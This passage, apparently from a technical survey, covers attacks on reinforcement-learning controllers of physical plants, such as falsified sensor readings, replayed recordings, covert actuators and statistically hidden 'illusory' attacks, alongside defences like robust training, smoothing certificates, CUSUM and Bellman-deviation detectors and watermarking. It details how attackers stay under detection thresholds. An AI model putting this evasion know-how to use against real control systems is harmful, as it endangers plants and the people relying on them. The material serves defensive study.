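Their own method starts from a bound on the damage. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any report within the budget. The measure of difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a policy drains with probability 0.9 at one reading and 0.7 at the next, and holds otherwise, the distance is 0.2. With R for the size of the largest single reward or cost, the damage from any state is at most

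2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] R D.

In the tank, γ is 0.8 and R is 21, so the bound is 882 D. No policy's total can exceed 105, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about 0.12. The tank's best policy switches completely from one action to another between neighbouring levels, so its D is 1. The formula is therefore a weak guarantee, but it suggests training policies to take similar actions at similar readings.

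During training, the software searches B(s) for the report that changes the action most, and subtracts from the training objective a penalty proportional to that change. For policies that draw their commands from a normal distribution, it measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute than total variation and gives an upper bound on it. When the two distributions have the same variance, the divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice that variance. If a false reading moves the average pump speed from 40 to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20, the divergence is 100 / 800 = 0.125, and the total variation distance is at most √(0.125 / 2) = 0.25.

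Such a penalty treats all changes of action equally, although some matter much more than others. In the tank, the gap between the best and worst actions is 3 at the low level, 5 at the middle level and 20 at the high level. WocaR, a later method, weights the penalty by this gap, which concentrates training on the high level, where a mistake would cause an overflow.

### Training against the worst case

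Since an attacker can learn the best attack on a fixed policy, a designer can train the controller against such an attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* took this approach in 2021, alternating between training the attacker with the controller frozen and training the controller with the attacker frozen. The controller learns to face an attacker that plans ahead, but every round requires training the attacker as well. Sun and Zheng consider the method too computationally demanding for controllers that work from images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that two later methods, which treat attack and defence as a game, each need more than twenty hours of training even on relatively simple simulated robots.

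WocaR estimates the controller's worst-case value directly, as the equation for W does for the tank, instead of training an attacker. It adds this estimate to the training objective. Training then favors a controller that avoids situations in which a false reading would be disastrous, and that acts steadily if it enters one. Similarly, a tank operator might keep the water a little lower so that a false reading would do less harm.

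Both approaches assume an attack budget. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this assumption matters. They took an already trained controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, and trained it further against attacks of one fixed size. It then withstood attacks of that size but did much worse against noticeably smaller or larger ones. Training against attacks of random size gave protection over a wider range.

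### Reasoning about what the true state could be

The methods so far treat the reported state as the true state. Sun and Zheng's controller instead considers every state the system could actually be in, given the report. It finds each action's worst Q-value across those states and picks the action whose worst value is best.

If the tank's reading is "middle" and may be wrong by one level, the true level could be any of the three. According to the Q-table, filling could then cost 25, holding 9 and draining 8, so the controller drains. At "low" it fills and at "high" it drains, as before. (This example uses the table from normal operation. In Sun and Zheng's algorithm, the controller learns its table under simulated attack and chooses actions by the same pessimistic rule in training and in use.)

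Assuming the worst about each reading separately wastes information, because the controller also has a record of its own past commands. Sun and Zheng therefore have it keep a belief, a list of the true states that are still possible. After each action, the controller computes which states could follow from those on the list, then removes any that the new reading rules out. For example, if all three tank levels are possible and the controller drains the tank, the level must then be low or middle. If the next reading is "high", that rules out low, so the false reading reveals that the level is middle.

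The table compares total costs when the attacker can shift each reading by one level. Each cell gives the totals from the low, middle and high levels.

| Policy | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 5 / 0 / 5 | 21.8 / 21 / 25 |
| Always hold | 20 / 0 / 25 | 20 / 0 / 25 |
| Pessimistic | 13.9 / 11.1 / 13.9 | 20 / 16 / 17.8 |
| Pessimistic with belief | 13.9 / 11.1 / 16.1 | 15.1 / 13.9 / 16.1 |

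Pessimism lowers the worst total from 25 to 20, and the belief lowers it further to 16.1. In normal operation, however, the total from the middle level rises from 0 to 11.1, because the controller can't distinguish a true "middle" from a false one and keeps moving water in and out.

But if the operator takes one trusted measurement of the level by hand at the start, the belief contains a single level from then on, and false readings have no effect. This works because the tank in the example is perfectly predictable. With uncertain inflow and demand, the list of possible levels grows again after every step.

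The method also needs a reliable estimate of ε and a model of the plant. For complicated plants, computing the exact list is infeasible, so Sun and Zheng train a neural network to produce a few guesses at the true state. When the observations are images, they first clean them with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They leave open how well an attacker could do by deliberately manipulating the belief.

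### Proven floors

All these methods can fail against an untried attack. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can reduce performance below a given level.

Some certificates prove, separately for each step, that no permitted falsification would change the controller's action. If the proof fails at one step, these certificates no longer give a useful guarantee about the total reward for the episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward directly. In Pong, for example, the controller's action matters when the ball is near its paddle but hardly matters when the ball is moving away, so a certificate for the total reward can tolerate some wrong actions.

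Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it. The designer measures how often the controller succeeds under this noise without an attack, where success can mean any total reward above a chosen threshold. If that success rate is p, then under attack it is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Here ε is the budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared falsifications. With p = 0.95 and ε = σ, the floor is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 0.74. With ε = 2σ, it is 0.36.

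The proof first reduces the problem to a simple attack that uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. Kumar and colleagues show that no attack within the budget can push any controller's success rate below the rate that this simple attack leaves in the worst combination of plant and policy with the same p. The noise on the attacked number normally has mean 0, and the attack shifts its mean to ε. In the worst case, the controller succeeds exactly when the noisy value stays below some cut-off k. Without an attack this has probability p, so k = σ Φ⁻¹(p). With the attack, the probability is Φ((k − ε)/σ), which is the formula.

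The floor holds even against an attacker who uses everything that has happened so far, including past noise, and saves the budget for critical moments. But the attacker may change only the observations, and must choose each falsification before the controller draws the noise for that step. The noise must be normal, independent and equally strong in every component of the observation, and the episode must end after a finite number of steps. The proof requires no assumptions about the plant or the policy, and no one can prove a higher floor from p, ε and σ alone.

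Because the budget covers the whole episode, longer attacks use more of it. Suppose the tank has one level sensor and σ is 0.2 metres. Shifting twenty readings by 0.05 metres each uses 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22 metres of budget, which leaves a floor of 0.70 if p is 0.95. The slow drift that evaded the tank's alarm, in which the error grows by 0.05 metres per reading until it reaches one metre, uses 2.68 metres. This is more than thirteen times σ, so the certificate gives no protection against it.

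Increasing σ usually lowers p. If doubling σ to 0.4 metres reduced the normal success rate from 0.95 to 0.80, the floor would fall from 0.74 to 0.63 for a budget of 0.2 metres but rise from 0.36 to 0.44 for a budget of 0.4 metres.

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the video games Pong and Freeway and on two standard control problems of balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In Pong and pole balancing, the proven minimum average reward with smoothing was higher than what an undefended controller obtained under a practical attack.

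### Certificates for controllers that avoid risk

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September 2026, prove floors for an objective that penalises variation as well. For a total reward X, the objective is

(1/β) log E[ exp(βX) ] ≈ mean of X + (β/2) × variance of X,

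with β below zero for a controller that avoids risk. At β = −0.6, a controller whose reward is normally distributed with mean 12 and variance 9 scores 12 − 0.3 × 9 = 9.3. It ranks below one that always earns 10.

The exact set of possible attacks is too complicated to optimise over, so Li, Panda and Xiang replace it with a larger, simpler set. This set contains every course of events whose probabilities differ from those in normal operation by at most a certain amount. Finding the worst case over it reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which standard software can solve. The calculation uses averages over simulated runs, so the floor includes a margin for sampling error and holds with 99 per cent confidence.

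This certificate relies on a stronger assumption than policy smoothing does, because its derivation assumes the attacker falsifies only the initial observation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for the success rate, whereas Li, Panda and Xiang assume it. For budgets measured by the square root of the summed squares, the earlier proof gives good reason to expect that the new floors also hold against later falsifications, but Li, Panda and Xiang don't work this out.

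The experiments used a simulated moon landing, the pole on a cart, and a machine that wears out and needs repair. Controllers trained to avoid risk generally had higher floors than those trained on the average alone, especially for large budgets. This held even when the floor was for average reward. But too much caution lowered the floors. In the moon landing, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

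The repair problem shows why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse controller sets that threshold lower. A worn machine is then so far past the threshold that a moderately false reading still leads to a repair. An extremely risk-averse controller repairs nearly new machines, and the repairs cost more than the protection is worth.

Li, Panda and Xiang present these results as curves without numerical tables, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. In the moon landing, the budgets run up to 1, which is twenty times the σ of 0.05. By the smoothing formula, the guaranteed minimum for a success rate of 0.95 falls below 0.01 when the budget is four times σ, so only the lower part of that range can support a useful guarantee.

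### When a small change has a large meaning

Penalties, pessimism and certificates all measure an attack by how far the falsified observation is from the true one. This can be the wrong measure for images. Many attacks change every pixel slightly, which rarely alters what the image shows, whereas removing a pedestrian changes only a few pixels but alters what a car should do.

Sun, Liu and colleagues used a diffusion model to demonstrate such attacks in November 2025. One variant alters the real view, for example by removing the pedestrian. The other shows an imagined but self-consistent sequence, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing. The table gives average scores over ten runs in Freeway, where the undefended controller scores 34.1 without an attack.

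| Defence | Altered view, every step | Altered view, at most one step in four | Imagined sequence, every step | Imagined sequence, at most one step in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| WocaR | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |

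SA-DQN uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and CAR-DQN is trained to reduce the largest error in its Q-values rather than a typical one. DP-DQN is Sun and Zheng's pessimistic controller with image cleaning. DMBP uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from recent observations. In the imagined sequence, the attacker is limited to steering the controller towards bad actions in one step in four. The last column counts these steps, but the false images continue between them.

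DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 against older attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15 of its 255 brightness levels. The imagined sequence lowered its score to 10.6, although its pictures were much closer to the true ones by a standard measure of visual similarity. They scored 0.999 on this measure, where identical pictures score 1, while pictures from the older attacks at their largest budget scored between 0.59 and 0.75.

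Sun and colleagues conclude that their attack breaks all known defences, which holds in Pong but less uniformly in their other tests. In Pong, no defended controller averaged better than −9.2 under any version of the attack. In Freeway, DMBP kept 31.0 of 34.1 points when the altered view appeared in at most a quarter of the steps. In Doom, under the same condition, four of the five defences kept between 61 and 66 of about 75 points. The attacker in these tests also has the unusual advantages of real-time access to the true state and full knowledge of the policy and its defences.

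Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker would want false images that change the scene's meaning, are consistent with earlier images, and stay close to the true scene. No attack they tested fully achieves all three. An object that suddenly disappears is inconsistent with what the controller saw before. An imagined sequence differs so much from reality that one trustworthy observation exposes it. A safety filter with its own sensor could also still block the harmful command.

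Smoothing certificates still hold for altered pictures if the total change stays within ε, because the proof does not depend on what the change means. However, Sun and colleagues did not test a smoothed policy. The problem is also less severe for a tank controller that reads a single number, because a large change in meaning requires a large change in the reading, except near a threshold where the action switches.

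### The cost in normal performance

A defence that worsens a controller's everyday performance may do more harm than the attacks it prevents. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues compared standard training with training against the strongest attacker on four simulated walking robots. The table shows average rewards without an attack and under the worst of six attacks.

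| Robot | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced normal performance by between 32 and 72 per cent. It would raise average reward for Ant only if the worst attack occurred in more than 44 per cent of runs, and for HalfCheetah only if it occurred in more than 74 per cent. Few machines are attacked that often. However, average reward is a poor guide when one successful attack can wreck the plant, and these rewards do not include repair costs.

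Li, Lv and colleagues argue that much of this loss comes from the training method. They assume that no falsification within the budget is large enough to change which action is best, so the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack. Training by small improvements may never find that policy, because it stops wherever no small change helps, and a strong attacker creates many such stopping points where performance is poor. In one of their constructed examples, with two states and two actions, robust training stops at a policy whose gain over the worst policy is less than half the gain from standard training.

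Whether this reply applies depends on the plant. In the three-level tank, an error of one level always changes the best action, so the assumption fails, and a controller that trusts no reading cannot avoid the loss from caution. An error of a few centimetres seldom changes the best action, so a better training method could recover most of the loss. Li, Lv and colleagues propose one, BARPO, which adjusts the attacker's strength during training instead of keeping it at the maximum. They report that it consistently outperforms ordinary robust training, with and without an attack.

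Schott and colleagues also weaken the attacker, but separately in each situation. They imagine a robot that must cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker removes all useful information on the bridge, no policy can cross, and the controller learns nothing from the attempt. In open terrain, the same attack leaves room to recover. They therefore allow only reward-preserving attacks, which leave a fixed share α of the possible reward within reach:

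best value under this attack ≥ worst value + α (normal value − worst value).

"Normal value" is the best achievable without an attack, and "worst value" is the best achievable under the strongest permitted attack. If these are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to reach 68. α also determines how cautious the controller becomes. It switches to a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds roughly α / (1 − α) times the loss in normal operation, or 1.5 times when α is 0.6.

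In practice, a neural network estimates how much reward would remain after an attack of each size, and the training software uses these estimates to pick the size. On HalfCheetah, α = 0.6 gave the best results. The controller outperformed those trained with random attack sizes, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. The main comparison covers only this robot, with three training runs per setting and attacks only on observations.

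## Detection of attacks that try to stay hidden

Robust training makes false readings less harmful but doesn't detect them. A detector checks the readings and raises an alarm when they look wrong. It can limit the damage even if it never raises an alarm, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to choose a weaker or slower attack.

### Residual tests

Most detectors in control engineering use the residual, the difference between a reading and the value that a model of the plant predicts. Suppose the level of the water tank changes at each step by an amount u that the controller orders, plus a random disturbance w with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. The predicted reading is the previous reading plus u, so in normal operation the residual is w.

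The chi-squared test squares the residual, divides it by its normal variance, and raises an alarm if the result, often summed over several readings, exceeds a threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better at catching slow drifts. To catch a downward drift, it adds up how far each reading falls below its prediction, subtracting a small allowance each time and resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

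The tank's simple jump alarm missed an attacker who lowered the reading by 0.05 metres at a time. A CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.02 metres and a threshold of 0.15 metres catches the same attacker after five or six readings, because each one adds about 0.03 metres to the running total. To have a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the attacker must slow down to about 0.01 metres per reading. An error of one metre then takes a hundred readings instead of twenty, which gives someone more time to inspect the tank.

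### Replayed recordings and watermarks

Residual tests fail against an attacker who plays back old readings. The controller computes its commands from the recording, so it issues the same commands as when the recording was made. Its predictions then match the recording too, and the residuals reflect only the disturbances present at that time. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves for linear systems that the chi-squared test then raises alarms exactly as often as it does without an attack. However, if the controller's internal estimate of the state diverges from the recording instead of converging to it, the residual grows without limit and reveals the attack, as *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains.

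A watermark makes the present distinguishable from the past. At each step the controller adds a secret random amount e, with standard deviation s, to its command, and includes e in its prediction. A genuine reading responds to e, so the residual is still w. A recorded reading responds to the e′ of an earlier day, and the residual becomes

w′ + e′ − e,

where w′ is the disturbance at the time of the recording. With σ for the standard deviation of w, the variance of the residual rises from σ² to σ² + 2s². The residual is also correlated with the secret signal. The average of residual × e is zero for genuine readings and −s² for replayed ones.

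If s is 0.02 metres, the same as σ, the variance triples, and after 25 readings the expected correlation is five standard errors from zero. If s is 0.01 metres, reaching five standard errors takes 100 readings.

The watermark also disturbs the water level. With a linear controller, it doubles the level's variance when s is 0.02 metres and raises it by a quarter when s is 0.01 metres. Halving the watermark therefore cuts the added variance to a quarter, but detection takes four times as long. Control engineers usually measure the loss in control performance by the expected squares of the plant's deviations and of the commands. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) looks for the best trade-off between this loss and detection. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) proposes capping the loss and choosing the watermark that makes detection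 most likely within that cap.

*Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) feeds a delayed version of the state back into the command as a watermark, instead of adding noise. In an example it discusses, detection and control performance are at least comparable to those with added noise. The method is much harder to analyze, and its general superiority is hoped for but not yet established.

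All watermarks depend on secrecy. An attacker who sees the commands and has a good model of the plant can compute how the plant would have responded to them, including to the watermark. Rani (2023) points out in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* that studies of attackers with complete knowledge have to assume that these attackers cannot see the commands, since they would otherwise be undetectable. A man in the middle does see the commands, so only errors in the attacker's model can reveal the attack.

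### Bellman Deviation Detection

A controller that has learned only a Q-function has no model with which to predict the next reading. Rani and Franceschetti use the Q-function itself as the reference. After each step, their detector, Bellman Deviation Detection, computes

d = Q̂(s, a) − c − γ min over b of Q̂(s′, b),

where Q̂ is the learned Q-function, c the cost of the step and s′ the reported next state. This is the temporal-difference error, the same correction that drives Q-learning, with its sign reversed. (Rani and Franceschetti work with rewards, which changes nothing essential.) The detector keeps a separate average of d for every pair of state and action and ignores pairs with too few visits. It raises an alarm if the largest average, regardless of sign, exceeds

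(1 + γ) ε̄,

where ε̄ is a cautious estimate of the largest error in Q̂.

If the Q-function is exact and the readings are genuine, every average tends to zero, by the definition of the Q-function. An error in Q̂(s, a) can shift the average by up to ε̄, and errors in the values of the next states can shift it by up to γε̄. The threshold is the sum of these two bounds, so with enough data the detector almost never gives a false alarm.

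During an attack, the reported next states come from the attacker's model, with probabilities p̂ instead of the true p. This shifts the average for each pair by the value drift,

Σ [ p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a) ] [ c(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

in which the cost may also depend on the next state. Let Φ_min be the smallest size of this drift over all pairs. The errors in Q̂ can mask up to (1 + γ)ε̄ of it, so every average ends up at least Φ_min − (1 + γ)ε̄ away from zero. This exceeds the threshold if

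Φ_min > 2 (1 + γ) ε̄.

Rani and Franceschetti's information-advantage condition requires the controller to estimate the values of its actions more accurately than the attacker can imitate the plant.

For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.95, and the minimum drift must exceed 1.9 to guarantee an alarm. If the minimum drift is 2.5, every average during an attack is at least 1.55, which triggers the alarm. If the minimum drift is 1.5, the averages may be as low as 0.55, and the detector may miss the attack.

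The guarantee can hold for every policy only if the condition is met, since a policy might visit only the pair with the smallest drift. In practice, one frequently visited pair with a large drift is enough. But a defender cannot check the condition in advance, because Φ_min depends on the attacker's model. The first version of the algorithm, in Rani's thesis, needed a lower estimate of the attacker's error to set its threshold. The 2026 version needs only ε̄, which the defender can estimate from the controller's own data.

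### What the values cannot show

If the drift is zero, the detector sees nothing. The three-level tank, where γ is 0.8 and the values of the low, middle and high levels are 5, 0 and 5, has such a blind spot. Suppose the controller drains the tank at the middle level and the attacker reports that the level is now high. This is physically impossible, but Q(middle, drain) is 4, the step costs nothing, and

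d = 4 − 0 − 0.8 × 5 = 0,

exactly as if the attacker had reported the true level, low. A residual test would catch this report at once. If the attacker instead reports that the level is still in the middle, d is 4 and the deviation is obvious.

The defender also has no head start in the deterministic tank, because an attacker who has watched each transition once knows it perfectly, and the drift is then zero everywhere. The guarantee requires a plant with some randomness, whose probabilities take time to learn.

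In such a plant, the attacker's errors shrink with the square root of the number of observed steps. Rani and Franceschetti prove that simply counting how often each transition occurs is the attacker's best way to reduce the drift. An attacker who listens four times as long therefore halves the drift, and the controller has to halve the error in its Q-function to keep its advantage. Since the data needed to learn a Q-function grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, the controller needs four times as much experience too. With t_b for the attacker's learning time, the controller's required learning time grows in proportion to

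t_b (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³.

The factor that multiplies t_b is about 9 for γ = 0.4, 405 for γ = 0.8 and 3,610 for γ = 0.9. These values indicate how much harder detection becomes for a controller that plans far ahead, but they are not numbers of steps, because the formula leaves out constants. Rani and Franceschetti also claim that no detector can do better than this proportional growth, but their proof assumes the information-advantage condition, so it supports the claim only for detectors of this kind.

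Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a simulated random walk with eleven positions. The controller earns 5 at the centre and one less for each position away from it, and a chosen step succeeds 60 per cent of the time. When the controller had trained on 5,000 steps and the attacker on 1,000, the largest average stayed below the threshold in normal operation and rose above it under attack. They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of learning times. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts. The discount factor was 0.4, which favours the defender. They leave controllers based on neural networks to future work.

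An attacker can also hide by attacking only part of the time. If the attack is active for a fraction ν of the steps, the condition for guaranteed detection becomes νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄. When the attacker is active a quarter of the time, the guarantee holds only if the drift exceeds 7.6 instead of 1.9, but the attacker has only a quarter of the time to do damage.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, which matters most when an attack starts late. Suppose the detector has already averaged 10,000 genuine visits to a pair, the Q-function is exact, and the attack then causes a drift of 2.5. The average crosses 0.95 only after about 6,130 more visits, long after the tank would have overflowed. Averaging only recent visits would shorten the delay but make the averages noisier.

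### An actuator that disobeys

Another kind of attack leaves the readings genuine but changes what the machinery does. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the actuator, knows the policy and the plant, and replaces some of the ordered actions with others. The controller sees every state but learns its average reward only at the end.

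Santi and colleagues prove that a controller that can watch forever will eventually detect any deviation with certainty, unless the deviation leaves the probability of every transition unchanged, in which case it stays hidden. In one of their examples, two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, but earn rewards of 5 and 4. An actuator that replaces the first action with the second reduces the controller's reward by 1 each time without being detected. Substituting a mixture of actions can have the same effect. Finding the most harmful undetectable deviation is a linear programming problem, so a defender who knows the plant can compute the possible loss beforehand.

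In the three-level tank, the loss depends on the policy. Under the best policy, each ordered action is the only one that leads to the middle level, so if the actuator does anything else, the next reading shows it. The policy "always hold" is immune to false readings but vulnerable here, because filling a high tank leaves it high, just as holding does. The actuator can run the pump and make the tank overflow, at a cost of 21 per step instead of 5, without changing the level readings. An overflow sensor or a meter on the pump's electricity supply would reveal it.

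When the controller has only a limited time to watch, the actuator can also risk deviations that leave a faint trace. Santi and colleagues measure the trace by a form of relative entropy,

D = Σ τ(s) Σ T(s, s′) log₂ [ T(s, s′) / T̃(s, s′) ],

where τ(s) is the share of time that normal operation spends in state s, and T and T̃ are the transition probabilities under the ordered and the actual actions. The outer sum runs over s and the inner one over s′. If the controller knows which deviation to look for and keeps its false-alarm rate fixed, the probability of missing it after n steps falls roughly as 2 to the power of −nD.

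For example, suppose the plant spends half its time in a state from which it moves to two others with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the actuator changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. Then D is about 0.0186, and the probability of missing the deviation after 1,000 steps is about three in a million. If the actuator makes only half that change, to 0.75 and 0.25, the evidence per step, D, falls to about 0.0050, roughly a quarter of its earlier value, and the probability of missing the deviation rises to 3 per cent.

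This limits the total damage. If the harm is proportional to the deviation, an actuator must halve its deviation to stay hidden for four times as long, so it does only twice as much harm in total. Traceless deviations have no such limit, and their damage grows with every step.

A controller that doesn't know which deviation to expect can compare the observed frequencies of transitions with the normal ones and raise an alarm when their relative entropy exceeds a threshold. Santi and colleagues prove that, over long periods, no other test with equally rare false alarms is better at catching deviations. But a deviation too small to cross the threshold can continue indefinitely.

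They also suggest judging a policy by the policies close to it, because one with a slightly lower reward may be the safer choice if small deviations from it are less harmful. They give no simulations, and their results apply to plants with a finite number of states and actions.

### False readings that fit together

An attacker who alters observations can apply the same idea to whole sequences of readings. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sequences of observations and actions that the controller sees with and without the attack. If the divergence is zero, no statistical test on those sequences can detect the attack better than guessing.

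Their smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and one decision. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the first state then seems to occur 2/3 of the time. To stay perfectly hidden, the attacker lies every time the first state occurs and half the time when the second does. Each state then appears as often as it should, but the controller keeps an expected reward of 1/6, which the attacker could have removed by lying every time.

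For longer tasks, the perfectly hidden attack starts with a false first observation, such as a pole that leans left instead of right. The attacker simulates the plant from that false state, using the controller's real actions, and reports the simulated states. A watermark doesn't reveal the attack, because the simulation responds to it too. The attacker needs an exact model of the plant and control of the whole observation.

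Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained an attacker to do as much damage as possible within a limit on the divergence. They tested it against a detector that combines a model of how states follow one another, learned from normal operation, with a CUSUM rule that gives a false alarm in 3 per cent of episodes. The table compares this attacker with one trained only to do damage. Both attackers may change an observation by up to 0.2, on a scale where the largest normal value is 1.

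| System | Reward, no attack | Reward, ordinary attack | Detected | Reward, hidden attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

In three of the four systems, avoiding detection reduced the damage the attacker caused by between 29 and 34 per cent. In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, it reduced the damage very little. A detector of this kind therefore limits the attacker, but the remaining damage is still severe.

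The experiments also show why robust training needs to be paired with a detector. Policy smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61 per cent at a budget of 0.05, but by only 15 per cent at 0.2. The detector caught the ordinary attacks that smoothing could not counter, but neither worked against the hidden attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may not be enough and that the sensors and their connections also need protection.

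People did no better than the software. Ten university students watched short clips of the pendulum and the pole and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81 per cent of the clips with the ordinary attack, 32 per cent of those with the hidden attack, and 34 per cent of those with no attack. The study had ten viewers and used clips of at most 100 frames, so its results may not apply to an experienced operator who has watched the same plant for years.

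### The cost of false alarms

If a controller runs one episode an hour and an attacker strikes once a year, a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 3 per cent gives about 263 false alarms for every real one. Operators who have investigated a hundred false alarms may well ignore the real one.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets the attacker do more without being detected. In the tank, doubling the CUSUM allowance from 0.02 to 0.04 metres lets an attacker drift by about 0.03 metres per reading with little risk of detection, three times as fast as before. Varying the threshold at random makes it harder for the attacker to know how much will go undetected.

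Some false alarms come from real changes in the plant. A worn pump moves less water than it did when the controller was trained, so the temporal-difference errors grow even without an attack. Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting such changes to future work.

A watermark can help tell some faults from attacks. Strange readings from a faulty sensor still respond to the secret signal, whereas a recording replayed by an attacker does not. In simulations of a sensor fault in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017), the chi-squared test raised an alarm and a test of the correlation with the watermark did not. An operator who runs both tests can send a technician when only the chi-squared test raises an alarm and suspect an intruder when both do. The correlation test also detected attacks better in the paper's simulations.

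### After the alarm

An alarm prevents damage only if it leads to a useful response. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume in their scoring that an attacker gains nothing from an episode in which the detector goes off, but they acknowledge that a real system may have no suitable response. A drone in flight, for example, cannot simply stop and wait for an operator the way a tank can.

One automatic response to a suspicious reading is to replace it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) leaves the policy unchanged and adds two neural networks. The first learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags any observation it reproduces badly. The second estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on this estimate until the readings look normal again. The second network learns from artificially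 falsified records, so training never requires running the real machine under attack.

The defence was tested on five simulated robots, with two policies for each. Without an attack, the detector was right at least 95 per cent of the time, and the policies kept between 91 and 100 per cent of their reward. Robust training usually causes a much larger loss. Under the worst of four attacks, the defended policies did better than policies trained against a learned attacker in five of the ten cases. For one HalfCheetah policy, the defence raised the reward under one attack from 1,770 to 8,946.

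Those attackers did not know about the defence. When Xiong and colleagues let the attacker also target the detector and the replacement network, the reward fell by up to another 28 per cent in some cases but rose in others, once by 63 per cent. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, since the old attack is still available, so these increases suggest that the search for an adaptive attack often failed to find the best one.

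Another response is to switch to a more cautious policy. The tank's controller could normally use its best policy and, after an alarm, switch to the pessimistic one until an inspection shows that the readings are sound. Caution then reduces performance only after an alarm. But an attacker who cannot deceive the controller unnoticed can still reduce its performance by sending an obviously false reading, which triggers the alarm and forces the controller into the pessimistic policy.

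## Keeping the attacker's model of the system wrong

An attacker who gets past a good detector usually has a good model of the plant. Most outsiders have to build that model by eavesdropping, so a defender can make the eavesdropping take longer or make the resulting model wrong by the time the attacker uses it.

### Why hidden damage usually takes a model

An attacker who alters the commands changes the plant's behavior, and the change appears in the sensor readings unless the attacker removes it. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) describes how an attacker can do this in a linear system. The attacker simulates the plant's response to only the malicious part of the commands and subtracts that response from the true readings. The resulting readings have exactly the same statistics as in normal operation, including the effect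 of any watermark.

The subtraction works only if the simulation is accurate. Suppose extra pumping raises the water tank's level by 0.10 metres between two readings, but the attacker believes the figure is 0.05. The reported level then drifts upwards by an unexplained 0.05 metres per reading. A CUSUM test like the one described earlier, set to detect upward drift, would catch this after about six readings.

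Eavesdropping can make the simulation accurate, because the traffic contains each command together with its result.

### How long the attacker must listen

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse an attacker who sees every reading x and command u of the plant

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + uₖ + wₖ,

where w is a random disturbance with variance σ². The attacker knows everything except the number a. After listening for L steps, the attacker has an estimate â, takes over both channels, and sends the controller false readings v that follow the same equation with â in place of a. The controller knows a, so it subtracts a vₖ + uₖ from each new reading and is left with

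a fresh disturbance + (â − a) vₖ.

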